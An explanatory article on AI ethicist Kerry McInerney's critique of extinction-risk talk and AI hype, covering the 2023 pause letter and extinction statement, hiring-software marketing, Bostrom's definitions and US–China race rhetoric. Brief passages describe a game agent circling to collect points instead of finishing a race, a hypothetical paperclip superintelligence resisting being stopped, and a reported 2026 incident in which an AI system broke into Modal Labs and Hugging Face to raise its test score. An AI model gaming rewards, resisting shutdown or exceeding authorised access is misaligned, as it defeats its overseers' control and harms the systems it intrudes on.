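# Kerry McInerney's critique of existential-risk framings and AI hype

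## Who is Kerry McInerney, and what was the 2023 argument about AI extinction?

Kerry McInerney is an AI ethicist at the University of Auckland who studies how ideas about gender and race shape AI systems and the stories people tell about them. She also criticizes AI hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI's power, and she counts predictions of doom as hype along with sales talk. In the University of Auckland's *Take 10 with... Kerry McInerney*, a short interview, she describes a big part of her research as an attempt "to puncture both the positive and negative hype that surrounds AI". The negative hype comes from "AI doomers", who expect the world to be ended by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The positive hype comes from Silicon Valley optimists who see no limit to what the new tools are good for. She worries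 that both may lead listeners to conclude that AI is inevitable, or that somebody else has already made the important choices. She wants people to feel free to use AI or to refuse it.

The background to the complaint about doom is the spring of 2023, when two short public texts, a letter and then a single sentence, brought the idea that AI might wipe out humanity to the attention of governments and newspapers. Researchers argued over whether the idea deserved that attention.

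### From gender studies to a computer science department

McInerney studied politics and gender before she worked on AI, and published her earlier work under the name Kerry Mackereth. She took a first degree in social and political sciences at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, followed by a master's and a doctorate in gender studies, according to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Dr Kerry McInerney (née Mackereth)*. Her research in those years dealt with gender-based injustice, particularly women who committed radical acts of political self-sacrifice.

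McInerney then held a postdoctoral post in gender and technology before moving to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre on AI, where she co-led a project on how AI affects international relations. She also held a fellowship at the AI Now Institute, a policy think tank in New York. By 2026 she had left AI Now and become a lecturer in the University of Auckland's School of Computer Science, while remaining an associate fellow at the Leverhulme Centre, according to the Responsible Investment Association Australasia's *Dr Kerry McInerney*. She told the University of Auckland that the biggest surprise of her research was landing in a computer science department as a humanist and social scientist.

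McInerney has written about whether AI recruitment tools can remove bias from hiring, a century of AI scientists in popular film, and the supposed "arms race" in AI between the United States and China. She says in Corpus Christi College's *Dr Kerry McInerney* that the arms race idea has very bad effects on people of Asian descent living in the West and keeps racial stereotypes going. She treats both the film scientist and the arms race as stories that can hurt people whether or not any machine works as its makers promise. She criticizes apocalyptic talk about AI in the same way, as a bigger story of this kind.

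McInerney does much of this work with others, most often Eleanor Drage, a senior research fellow at Cambridge who also works on feminism and AI. The two founded a podcast, *The Good Robot*, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and McInerney co-hosted it from 2021 to 2025. They asked each guest what good technology is, whether it is even possible, and how feminism can help people work towards it. In the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology*, the hosts explain that the title is a provocation and that they want to know whose idea of "good" wins out when people talk about technology. The guests on its more than one hundred episodes have included literary scholars, a mathematician, a union organiser who had worked at Apple, campaigners against surveillance on British mental health wards, and a researcher on lithium mining in Chile's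 Atacama desert. One episode discusses the open letter of March 2023.

Quoting the podcast requires some care, because an opinion voiced by a guest or by Drage is not McInerney's. The two hosts have similar but not identical views on this subject. In *What If We Got AI Right?*, Drage (2026) makes the related argument, under her own name, that obsessions with utopia and apocalypse get in the way of fixing an industry with real problems.

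McInerney's books are also collaborative. *Feminist AI*, which Oxford University Press published in October 2023, has four editors: Jude Browne, Stephen Cave, Drage and McInerney. Its contributors wrote 21 chapters, which range from the history of the programming language Logo to a critique of predictive policing, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Drage and McInerney alone edited *The Good Robot*, a collection of essays by feminist thinkers, activists and technologists, many of them former podcast guests. Bloomsbury published it on 22 February 2024, according to Gates Cambridge's *Why technology needs feminism* (2024). The two also wrote *Reprogram*, about how feminists are trying to change the AI industry. Princeton University Press announced it for 2026.

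### What an existential risk is

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A disaster would also count if some people survived but could never rebuild anything like a civilisation. A war or famine that killed millions would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity as a whole later recovered, because the loss would not be permanent.

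People can apply the term to asteroids or engineered viruses. The case for applying it to AI is less obvious and takes several steps. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) lays them out, although it argues that other risks should come first. If developers built AGI, they could use it to improve AI, including itself. Because it would learn faster than people do, each improvement might come sooner than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". The process would end in a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking.

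The danger comes from the difficulty of telling a machine what one wants, which researchers call the alignment problem. In one well-known case, developers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would lead it to win. The agent found that it could collect more points by going round in circles, and never finished the race. A thought experiment that Bostrom describes in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the same mistake to a superintelligence with the goal of making paper clips. The machine doesn't need to be malicious or become conscious to be dangerous. It takes resources from everything else to make more paper clips. When people try to stop it, it has a reason to resist, because it can't make paper clips if it is stopped, and it is cleverer than they are.

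This argument could fail at several steps. AGI may be far away, self-improvement may run into limits, or developers may catch bad goals while systems are still weak enough to correct. Experts who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about how likely each step is. The worry was well known before ChatGPT. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark publicly warned about superintelligence in 2014, but the worry reached a new audience in 2023.

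### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable. To justify it, the letter asked whether humanity should build nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether it should risk losing control of its civilisation.

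The letter also used OpenAI's own words against the company. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter's signatories agreed and said that point had come.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported on it for *Fortune*. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew the headlines. Emad Mostaque, who founded and ran the AI company Stability AI, also signed, so the protest came partly from within the industry.

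The extinction statement came two months later, on 30 May, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. In 22 words, it says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. According to that preamble, in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The short statement was meant to open up discussion and let experts who took those risks seriously see how many others did.

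The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and more than a hundred professors of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed the three leading AGI companies, also signed. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed too, but none from Meta did. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

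The pause letter and the extinction statement were similar in mood but asked for very different things. The letter called on every AI laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, set a minimum length for the pause and demanded verification. A company that kept training a larger model would plainly have ignored it. The extinction statement only ranked the problem's importance. It set no deadline and named no one who had to act, so a chief executive could sign it without delaying any training. That brevity probably explains why so many people who disagreed about policy could sign, but it also left room for suspicion about why the builders of a technology would announce that it might kill everyone and then keep building it.

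### Extinction first or present harms first

Researchers who put extinction first are often said to work on AI safety, and those who put present harms first on AI ethics. The labels are loose, since both groups study how AI affects society and how to make it turn out well. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people). People who put extinction first argue that it is irreversible, so the work has to come before the danger is plain because nobody could learn from the mistake. The argument for starting with present harms is that they already have victims, researchers have documented them, and nobody has yet properly tried the remedies that exist. Each side tends to see the other as competing for the same attention and money.

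Replies to the extinction statement began the day it came out. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely because a superintelligence would run into many physical limits. It also argued that researchers who deal with tangible problems as they arise will reduce existential risk too, so guarding against extinction doesn't require making it a global priority.

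Part of the case for waiting depended on forecasts, some of which have not held up. Brookings argued in July 2025 that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician, so there was plenty of time to work on alignment. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. The arguments based on victims and remedies do not depend on that forecast.

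Many people took both extinction risk and present harms seriously. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the doomsday risks were real but were no reason to stop talking about present harms. The Center for AI Safety itself mentioned misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment as immediate risks when it announced its statement.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when the heads of AI companies called for international cooperation to slow AI development. This followed a series of hacking incidents involving AI and a warning from an employee who was resigning from Anthropic. Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, collected reactions in New Zealand, including those of Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington. Lensen saw opinion splitting between people who think AI will make us extinct and people who think it is all hype.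 He advised a bit of scepticism about the companies' motives, since the story might help their marketing or keep out new competitors, but he also wanted a national institute to prepare for both existential and existing harms.

Lensen's suspicion about motives resembles one part of McInerney's critique, which consists of three claims. A person could accept any one of them and reject the others. The industry-interest claim is that apocalyptic and utopian stories about AI both benefit the companies that build it. The definition claim is that the usual definition of "existential risk" wrongly leaves out catastrophes suffered by particular groups, including women and racialised people (those whom a society sorts and treats as belonging to a race). The distraction claim is that attention to extinction takes attention or resources away from present harms. McInerney sometimes states this last claim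 mildly. She told Corpus Christi College that AI "taking over the world" was an interesting question, but one "probably getting a little bit too much airtime" compared with others, such as what AI does to the environment.

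## How do stories of doom and salvation serve the AI industry?

The claim that stories of doom and salvation serve the AI industry starts from a belief the two stories share. People who expect AI to cure every disease and people who expect it to kill everyone both think that a handful of companies are building one of the most powerful things anyone has ever made. That belief is very valuable to a company trying to raise money.

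### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the claim goes like this:

1. In both stories, AI is immensely powerful.
2. In both, its arrival is only a matter of time.
3. If something that powerful is on its way, the people to ask about it seem to be the people building it, so governments and journalists turn to them.
4. Everybody else concludes that the important choices belong to someone else, and stops asking whether to have the technology at all.

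McInerney cares most about the fourth step. She told the University of Auckland that she wants people to feel free to refuse AI, and that she sometimes feels hopeless about how much power a few Big Tech companies hold. She thinks their approach to AI is "quite broken", and that many good uses of AI may not fit "Big Tech's profit imperative". In those remarks, she doesn't accuse the companies of spreading fear for profit. Her version of the claim depends only on how the stories affect listeners, regardless of who tells them or why. Other critics do accuse the companies of that motive, which requires different evidence.

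Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has told both stories. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the good that AI could do in biology, economic development and even world peace. Its 38-page sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), describes the dangers on the way there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), the sequel's introduction describes "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in which humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Those phrases contain the first two steps almost word for word. In them, Amodei doesn't mention who is handing over this power, although Anthropic is one of the companies doing it. He would reject the label of doomer, since the same essay criticises "doomerism" for its exaggerated language, but an essay without exaggeration can still leave readers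 thinking that nobody can stop what is coming.

McInerney and Drage discussed inevitability in a 2023 podcast episode about the pause letter, *The Future of Life's Call for a Pause on 'Giant AI'*, subtitled "Doomsday or Distraction?". They say they explore the framing of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) as "foundational" and therefore inevitable. Developers use the term "foundation model" for a large model that other people adapt for their own products. The worry is presumably that the word makes one company's product sound like something everyone has to build on. The hosts also warn about "race" rhetoric, which implies that someone will finish building AI and that a country that holds back simply loses.

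The pause letter doesn't fit this argument neatly. The Future of Life Institute wrote that society had paused other dangerous technologies before, and added, "We can do so here" (*FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*). That is close to McInerney's own message that people can refuse. But the Institute also promised "a flourishing future with AI" and a long "AI summer" in which everyone would enjoy the rewards. It denied that the pace was inevitable but didn't question whether powerful AI should eventually arrive.

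Drage and McInerney later uploaded the episode again to correct their description of the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a founder of the Future of Life Institute. He is associated with the institute but was not a founder or founding member. The mistake doesn't affect their point about the word "foundational". It does matter a little, because an argument about whose interests a letter serves depends on correctly identifying who was behind it.

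### Hiring software that promises not to see race

The link between stories about AI and sales is easiest to see in companies' marketing. McInerney, then publishing as Kerry Mackereth, studied such marketing with Drage before the 2023 argument began. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) examined what three companies, Retorio, myInterview and HireVue, told employers about software for screening job applicants. They searched the companies' websites and white papers for "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", and analysed the passages they found. Retorio's site alone had 599 pages.

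With these products, an applicant generally recorded answers to interview questions. The software scored the recording on the "Big Five" personality traits (extroversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism), using the applicant's words and, in some products, face and gestures. A recruiter could then compare the scores with the kind of employee the company wanted. By the time of the paper, HireVue had dropped its video analysis after an outside audit and analysed keywords instead.

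The vendors promised fairness as well as speed. Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". myInterview said its software would encourage diversity because it focused on what candidates said and ignored how they looked. Drage and Mackereth checked ten video-interview tools on a trade publication's list and found that five claimed to reduce bias without offering evidence.

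Their main objection is that nobody can simply delete race and gender from an application. Amazon had found this out by 2018, when it gave up on a recruiting tool that had picked up indirect signs of gender in CVs and used them against women. Removing those signs would not be enough, because, as McInerney explained in TechHQ's *New study says AI recruitment tools don’t solve interview bias*, the qualities employers think make a good employee are themselves bound up with gender and race. A tool that looks for "confidence" or "culture fit" generally learns what those look like from the people a company has already hired.

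Drage and Mackereth also reject the idea that a face contains a personality that a camera can detect. They connect this idea to Katherine Blackford, who taught employers in the early twentieth century to judge applicants' character from their faces, using methods rooted in racist pseudoscience. They argue that the software helps to create the "ideal candidate" it is supposed to find, because applicants learn to perform for it. An employer can buy the software and feel that it has dealt with discrimination, while pay, promotions and harassment inside the company stay the same.

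Reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting had already tested one of these products, Retorio's video interview, with an actor. They found that glasses lowered the score for conscientiousness and a headscarf lowered the score for neuroticism. Putting a bookshelf or some art in the background gave an Asian test subject a much higher score for conscientiousness. Cambridge computer science undergraduates then built a similar tool, the Personality Machine, and put it online for people to try on themselves. According to the University of Cambridge, it gave radically different personality readings when users changed their expression, clothing, lighting or background. Euan Ong, one of the students, said that such models often pick up false connections between personality and irrelevant features of an image, such as its brightness.

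The students called their tool a toy version of what they believed companies used. It shows that the method is fragile, which is a problem in itself when the method decides who gets an interview, but it can't show that Retorio's product treats any group worse. Drage and Mackereth didn't test the products either, because the algorithms are mostly secret, and they accept that AI might help some employers recruit more diverse staff. They have strong evidence of what the vendors promised, but much weaker evidence of what the software did to applicants.

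Vendors and their supporters still make the promise. The World Economic Forum (2025) credited AI in recruitment with consistent feedback and less bias, and reported that some rejected candidates were more satisfied than accepted ones because the process had felt fairer. It also warned that software for delivering job advertisements can produce gender-skewed results in technical hiring even when the system is neutral. Human recruiters are biased too, so a tool that fails to remove gender could still treat women better than they do. In some field evidence, an AI assessor scored women and under-represented racial minorities higher than human evaluators did. That result would count against the claim that AI always makes hiring less fair, but it doesn't answer the objection to the word "blind", because a tool can produce better results for women while still taking gender into account.

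The claim that stories of salvation serve the industry has good support, at least in the market for AI hiring tools. The companies made an inflated claim about AI to customers who couldn't check it, in order to sell a product. Drage told the University of Cambridge that some vendors were wrapping "snake oil" in a shiny package, but also that the companies may not have been acting in bad faith. It is harder to show that stories of doom serve the industry, since no vendor has sold a hiring tool by presenting it as an existential risk.

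### Could a warning be good for business?

Critics have suggested that a company might profit from frightening people in two ways. Warnings that AI could destroy civilisation could serve as advertising, because they imply that it is capable enough for ordinary tasks such as writing emails. They could also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. If governments decide that AI is too dangerous for most people to build, companies that already have lawyers and safety teams can meet the new rules while smaller competitors can't.

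Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the second accusation in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit* reports that he accused rivals, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of playing up existential risk to capture regulation, a charge Hassabis called preposterous. By 2026 the accusation was so familiar that journalists predicted it. When Amodei proposed in June that the US government should be able to block dangerous AI systems, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of marketing through fear.

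Many of the people who gave the warning had no AI company to promote, which weakens both accusations. The pause letter's signatories included the historian Yuval Noah Harari as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Russell blames the industry for the opposite fault. He said in a talk reported by Fortune (2023) that governments had been "lulled into inactivity" by decades of hearing from tech companies that regulation stifles innovation. It would be odd to treat him as part of a campaign on those companies' behalf. Elon Musk, who also signed, fits the accusations better, because he announced his own AI company four months later.

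This objection weakens McInerney's argument less than it weakens the accusations about motive, because a professor with no financial stake in AI can still leave an audience feeling that AI is unstoppable. But her argument then needs evidence that audiences do come away feeling that way, and a list of signatories doesn't provide it.

A second difficulty is that an interested party may be telling the truth. If Amodei profits when people believe that AI is dangerous, that is a reason to give his word less weight, but not a reason to think that AI is safe. Who benefits from the argument about badly specified goals, with its example of the boat that went in circles collecting points, has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

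Reassurances about AI risk call for the same skepticism. In 2023 Meta was giving its models away for others to download, and strict licensing of AI would have threatened that business. LeCun therefore had a commercial reason to call extinction talk a ploy, just as Hassabis might have had one to engage in it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, told Bloomberg before the summit that he hoped "doomer" talk wouldn't dominate it. Heavy rules might drive competitors like Cohere out of the market. Nearly every public position on AI risk suits some company, so the fact that a company benefits from a position is little help in judging whether to believe it.

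The companies' conduct towards regulation is also mixed. Fortune reported in 2023 that tech giants had fought regulatory proposals in the past, and that many now supported AI laws while arguing for "balanced" ones. A company that wanted strict rules as a barrier against competitors would not usually fight them. Warning of catastrophe while resisting regulation fits the advertising explanation much better, since a warning like the extinction statement brings attention and costs the company almost nothing. A warning that cost a company money would be a better test of its motives.

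### The call to slow down in September 2026

Something closer to that test came in 2026. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described how an AI system, acting without human direction, had broken into the company Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

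The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them signed. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that each was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, written when fewer people had signed, collected the replies. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others accused large companies of trying to shut out smaller ones, which The Next Web said was "not a proven motive".

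The company heads followed on Saturday 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At ten in the morning, New York time, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that AI development had to be paced. An hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction that evening. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do.

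Amodei's most concrete proposal was to give independent evaluators lasting access to AI companies, with offices, badges and company laptops. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic committed to this at once and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The US government would help them coordinate and exempt them from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from making such agreements. More ambitious plans involved China, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves.

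Advertising does not explain this well. Executives who only wanted to impress customers could have published another short statement. Instead, OpenAI put off what might have been a record-breaking share sale, and both companies agreed to let outsiders watch them work. Break-ins had also happened, so the danger was no longer just a story. Still, the costs were modest next to the money involved. Berkowitz described the likely trade-off as between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches".

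The regulatory-capture explanation is stronger. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause at the time. Gomez, a critic of doom talk in 2023, objected that the plan would let a few powerful companies in one country set the limits for everyone. He said that rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that outside auditing would remain voluntary and under company control until the companies made their commitments firm and public.

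David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who opposed slowing down, proposed a way to tell whether the companies were sincere. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". That is a fair test of the companies' willingness to make sacrifices, but a harsh one, because a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. Altman did say that OpenAI needn't wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Each company can let evaluators in on its own, but training more slowly is a greater sacrifice, and the company heads mostly asked for an agreement on that.

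McInerney's version of the claim draws attention to what the company heads left out. They accepted that the speed of AI development is a choice, a real concession to critics of talk of inevitability, but they did not offer the public a choice about whether to have the technology. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. This reasoning makes caution depend on competition with China, and Drage and McInerney had warned about this sort of "race" rhetoric three years earlier. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested measures that wouldn't depend on the companies' goodwill, such as holding them accountable for the risks they create and limiting the electricity and water their data centres can use.

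The fourth step of the argument, in which the public gives up, looks weaker after September. Berkowitz described people panicking about doom scenarios, data centres becoming unpopular and legislators begging the House Speaker to keep Congress in session so they could do something about AI. People who think somebody else has already made all the choices don't usually behave like that. Some of the anger was probably about electricity bills, but Americans were plainly not resigned to AI after three years of frightening talk about it.

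Resignation was easier to find among people with no AI companies to promote. Several of the New Zealand academics whose comments Tribe collected that week doubted that anyone could arrange a slowdown. Kevin Shedlock, a computing lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, said "the cat is out of the bag" (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*). Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, was less gloomy and pointed out that rival states had agreed on limits to nuclear technology. She worried more that the conversation would centre on the most advanced models when sexual deepfakes were already hurting women and girls.

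New Zealand builds none of the largest models, so the feeling that others have made the decision is partly accurate. Shedlock and Andrew Lensen both moved on to the decisions the country could still make. Shedlock asked how AI would affect or benefit Māori, and what the country owed them under the Treaty of Waitangi. Lensen said New Zealanders were among the world's heaviest users of AI and among the most distrustful of it, and he thought the distrust was good. He wanted the country to adopt AI critically and responsibly, and to put its own interests ahead of Big Tech's.

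## Whose catastrophes count as existential?

Kevin Shedlock asked what AI would mean for Māori, whereas the usual definition of existential risk concerns the future of humanity as a whole. McInerney thinks this definition leaves out catastrophes that particular peoples have already suffered, many of them under colonial rule.

### What the definition leaves out

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A danger could be personal, local (affecting a group smaller than humanity) or global. It could also be endurable, meaning that the victims can recover or cope, or terminal, meaning that it kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a recession in one country is local and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or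 permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Genocide is Bostrom's example of a local terminal risk. He notes in brackets that it happened to several "Indian nations", and he puts permanent enslavement in the same category. He classes a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, even if it ruled the whole world, because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that it could be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. A famine in one colony would not be existential either, however badly it harmed the communities that starved.

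The definition doesn't mention human beings. Bostrom gives a later version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he writes that our descendants might change so much that they were no longer biologically human, and that this could be very desirable. Permanently ruling out such a change might be an existential catastrophe. So might "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. Either could happen without anybody being killed. Under this definition, the destruction of a whole people isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe.

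### McInerney's objection

McInerney made her case in the Good Robot episode *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. The guests, both humanities scholars, wrote *Calamity Theory* (2021), a book of three critiques of existential-risk thinking. McInerney's points are brief because she put them as questions to the guests, but they leave little doubt about her views.

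She said that Bostrom and most other leading thinkers in the field had not seriously grappled with race and colonialism. Her example was famine in the British Empire. She said people still don't understand the mass suffering it caused as "an existential risk to those groups that experienced it". She wanted the field to treat genocide and similar violence, which Bostrom calls "local", as existential and "not just kind of local risks".

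McInerney also objected to how the field pictures humanity. She found it "hyper-collective", with humanity as an undistinguished mass, and yet "strangely individual", with a central figure who is often male and often white. The two can fit together, because a writer who speaks of "humanity's potential" gives everyone a single future and then has to imagine somebody living in it. Presumably McInerney suspects that this person, who wants a longer life and a faster mind, looks a lot like the writer. She also pointed out that upgraded humans would need huge amounts of energy and raw materials, for the benefit of a few, while climate change hurts the world's poorest. As a feminist scholar, she asked why solidarity played such a small part in the field.

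Schuster and Woods supplied most of the detail, but the transcript seems to swap their names in places, so it is hard to tell who made which point. They said that the early philosophical model treated past genocides as blips on the way to a more intelligent future. They cited the Indigenous scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who finds it strange that white settlers now worry so much about apocalypse when Indigenous people have been living through one for centuries. They also described a lecture in which a well-known existential-risk scholar proposed studying how to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. They said most of those volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that the lecturer never mentioned asking them.

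In the episode, Drage objected mainly to the tone. She found it hard to read distressing things described so nonchalantly, and disliked Bostrom's names for kinds of catastrophe, such as "bangs" and "whimpers", which echo T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*.

The guests conceded that the field was changing fast and that their book dealt mostly with its early form. Many people in the field now do fairly ordinary policy analysis. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the field, likewise describes three waves of research, only the first of which was explicitly built on the hope of a technological utopia. McInerney's criticism fits Bostrom's early papers much better than it fits everyone who has since worked on existential risk.

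### Who is the threat and who is threatened?

In the same episode, McInerney said that China is often the external threat in these stories and white men in Silicon Valley are often the people at risk. She was drawing on her research into talk of an AI race between the United States and China, the subject of her paper "Yellow Techno-Peril", published in *Big Data & Society* in 2024. She had made a similar argument in an earlier essay for the AI Now Institute.

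The title refers to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear that Asian people would overrun the West. In The Good Robot's *Hot Take*, McInerney says this fear drove many of the laws against Asian immigration in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the 1980s, when Japan was making much of the world's advanced technology, it was joined by a newer stereotype that scholars call techno-Orientalism. This stereotype presents East Asia as technologically advanced but morally deficient, and its people as rather like machines.

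McInerney thinks talk of an AI race draws on both, along with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's idea of a "clash of civilizations". *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?* explains why that idea is dangerous. Huntington held that conflicts between civilisations are harder to settle than political or economic ones, because they are about what people are, which people can't change. If the contest over AI is such a conflict, China threatens the West just by existing. McInerney's main example is a 2021 report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called the AI competition "also a values competition".

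McInerney says that none of this excuses the Chinese state, whose persecution of the Uyghurs she condemns, and she acknowledges that the United States has real security interests. She objects when criticism of the Chinese government turns into suspicion of anyone of Chinese descent. On the podcast she cited the China Initiative, a programme the US government began in 2018 to counter economic espionage. By her account, 88 percent of the people prosecuted were of Chinese origin and very few of the cases succeeded, but many Chinese American academics became afraid to do their research or apply for federal funding.

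The 88 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a fair search for people spying for China would probably turn up many people with Chinese connections. The failed cases are stronger evidence, since they suggest that prosecutors were too ready to suspect people. It is harder to show that race explains the language of the AI race. McInerney points out that politicians don't describe Britain or Germany in this way, but those countries are American allies. The Soviet Union would be a better comparison, and Americans also talked about an arms race and a contest of values with the Soviets. Her argument is strongest in explaining why people readily accept such language and who is harmed by it.

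The language is still in use. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes a Palantir executive who, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". In an article from the University of Michigan, Tara Fickle, who teaches Asian American studies, also used techno-Orientalism to explain the Western reaction to DeepSeek. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that strong versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. McInerney has been working on a book, tentatively titled *Yellow Techno-Peril: Anti-Asian Racism and Artificial Intelligence*, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)*.

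This matters for the definition because "potential" can be interpreted in many ways. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) discusses the assumption that American AI would have better values than Chinese AI. For people who accept that view, which the paper calls "admittedly Euro- and US-centric", some dystopian futures could count as existential catastrophes. The definition could then include a world shaped by Chinese AI but exclude the destruction of an entire people. The paper doesn't endorse this view, and it warns that such views might themselves be dangerous if they feed an arms race. McInerney's argument on this point is similar.

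### Two replies

Bostrom had already answered the charge that his definition belittles genocide. He wrote in 2002 that calling a global risk endurable did not mean people should accept it or take it lightly. In his grid of risks, he even classes genocide as terminal, the same intensity as extinction. When McInerney talks about a catastrophe that was existential for the people who went through it, she describes roughly what he calls a local terminal risk.

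Famine is a harder case for McInerney than genocide. Even if researchers applied the word "existential" to each group separately, a famine would qualify only if it destroyed the group or permanently ruined its prospects. Ireland still has fewer people than it had before the famine of the 1840s, but the Irish survived as a people, as did the Bengalis after the famine of 1943. McInerney didn't say in the episode which famines she had in mind or how she would decide which ones count as existential.

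Bostrom's answer would be more convincing if he had stopped at the definition. In the same paper, he acknowledged that the worst disasters in history were tragic for the people immediately affected, but called them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", meaning that they hadn't changed the fate of the species. He was writing "from the perspective of humankind as a whole", and McInerney objects to making that the normal perspective.

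His 2013 paper also used simple arithmetic to make the category a priority. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, about ten million billion lives are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save, on average, 100 million of them. By that reckoning, the cut is worth a hundred times as much as preventing a famine that would kill a million people.

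Bostrom concluded that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should usually try to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He called this only a rule of thumb and accepted that there were other moral ends, but he also warned against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". In his arithmetic, existential catastrophe would outweigh an earthquake just as easily as a genocide, and the race of the victims makes no difference. But the arithmetic does rank catastrophes, so the reply that "existential" only describes their scope doesn't answer objections to that ranking.

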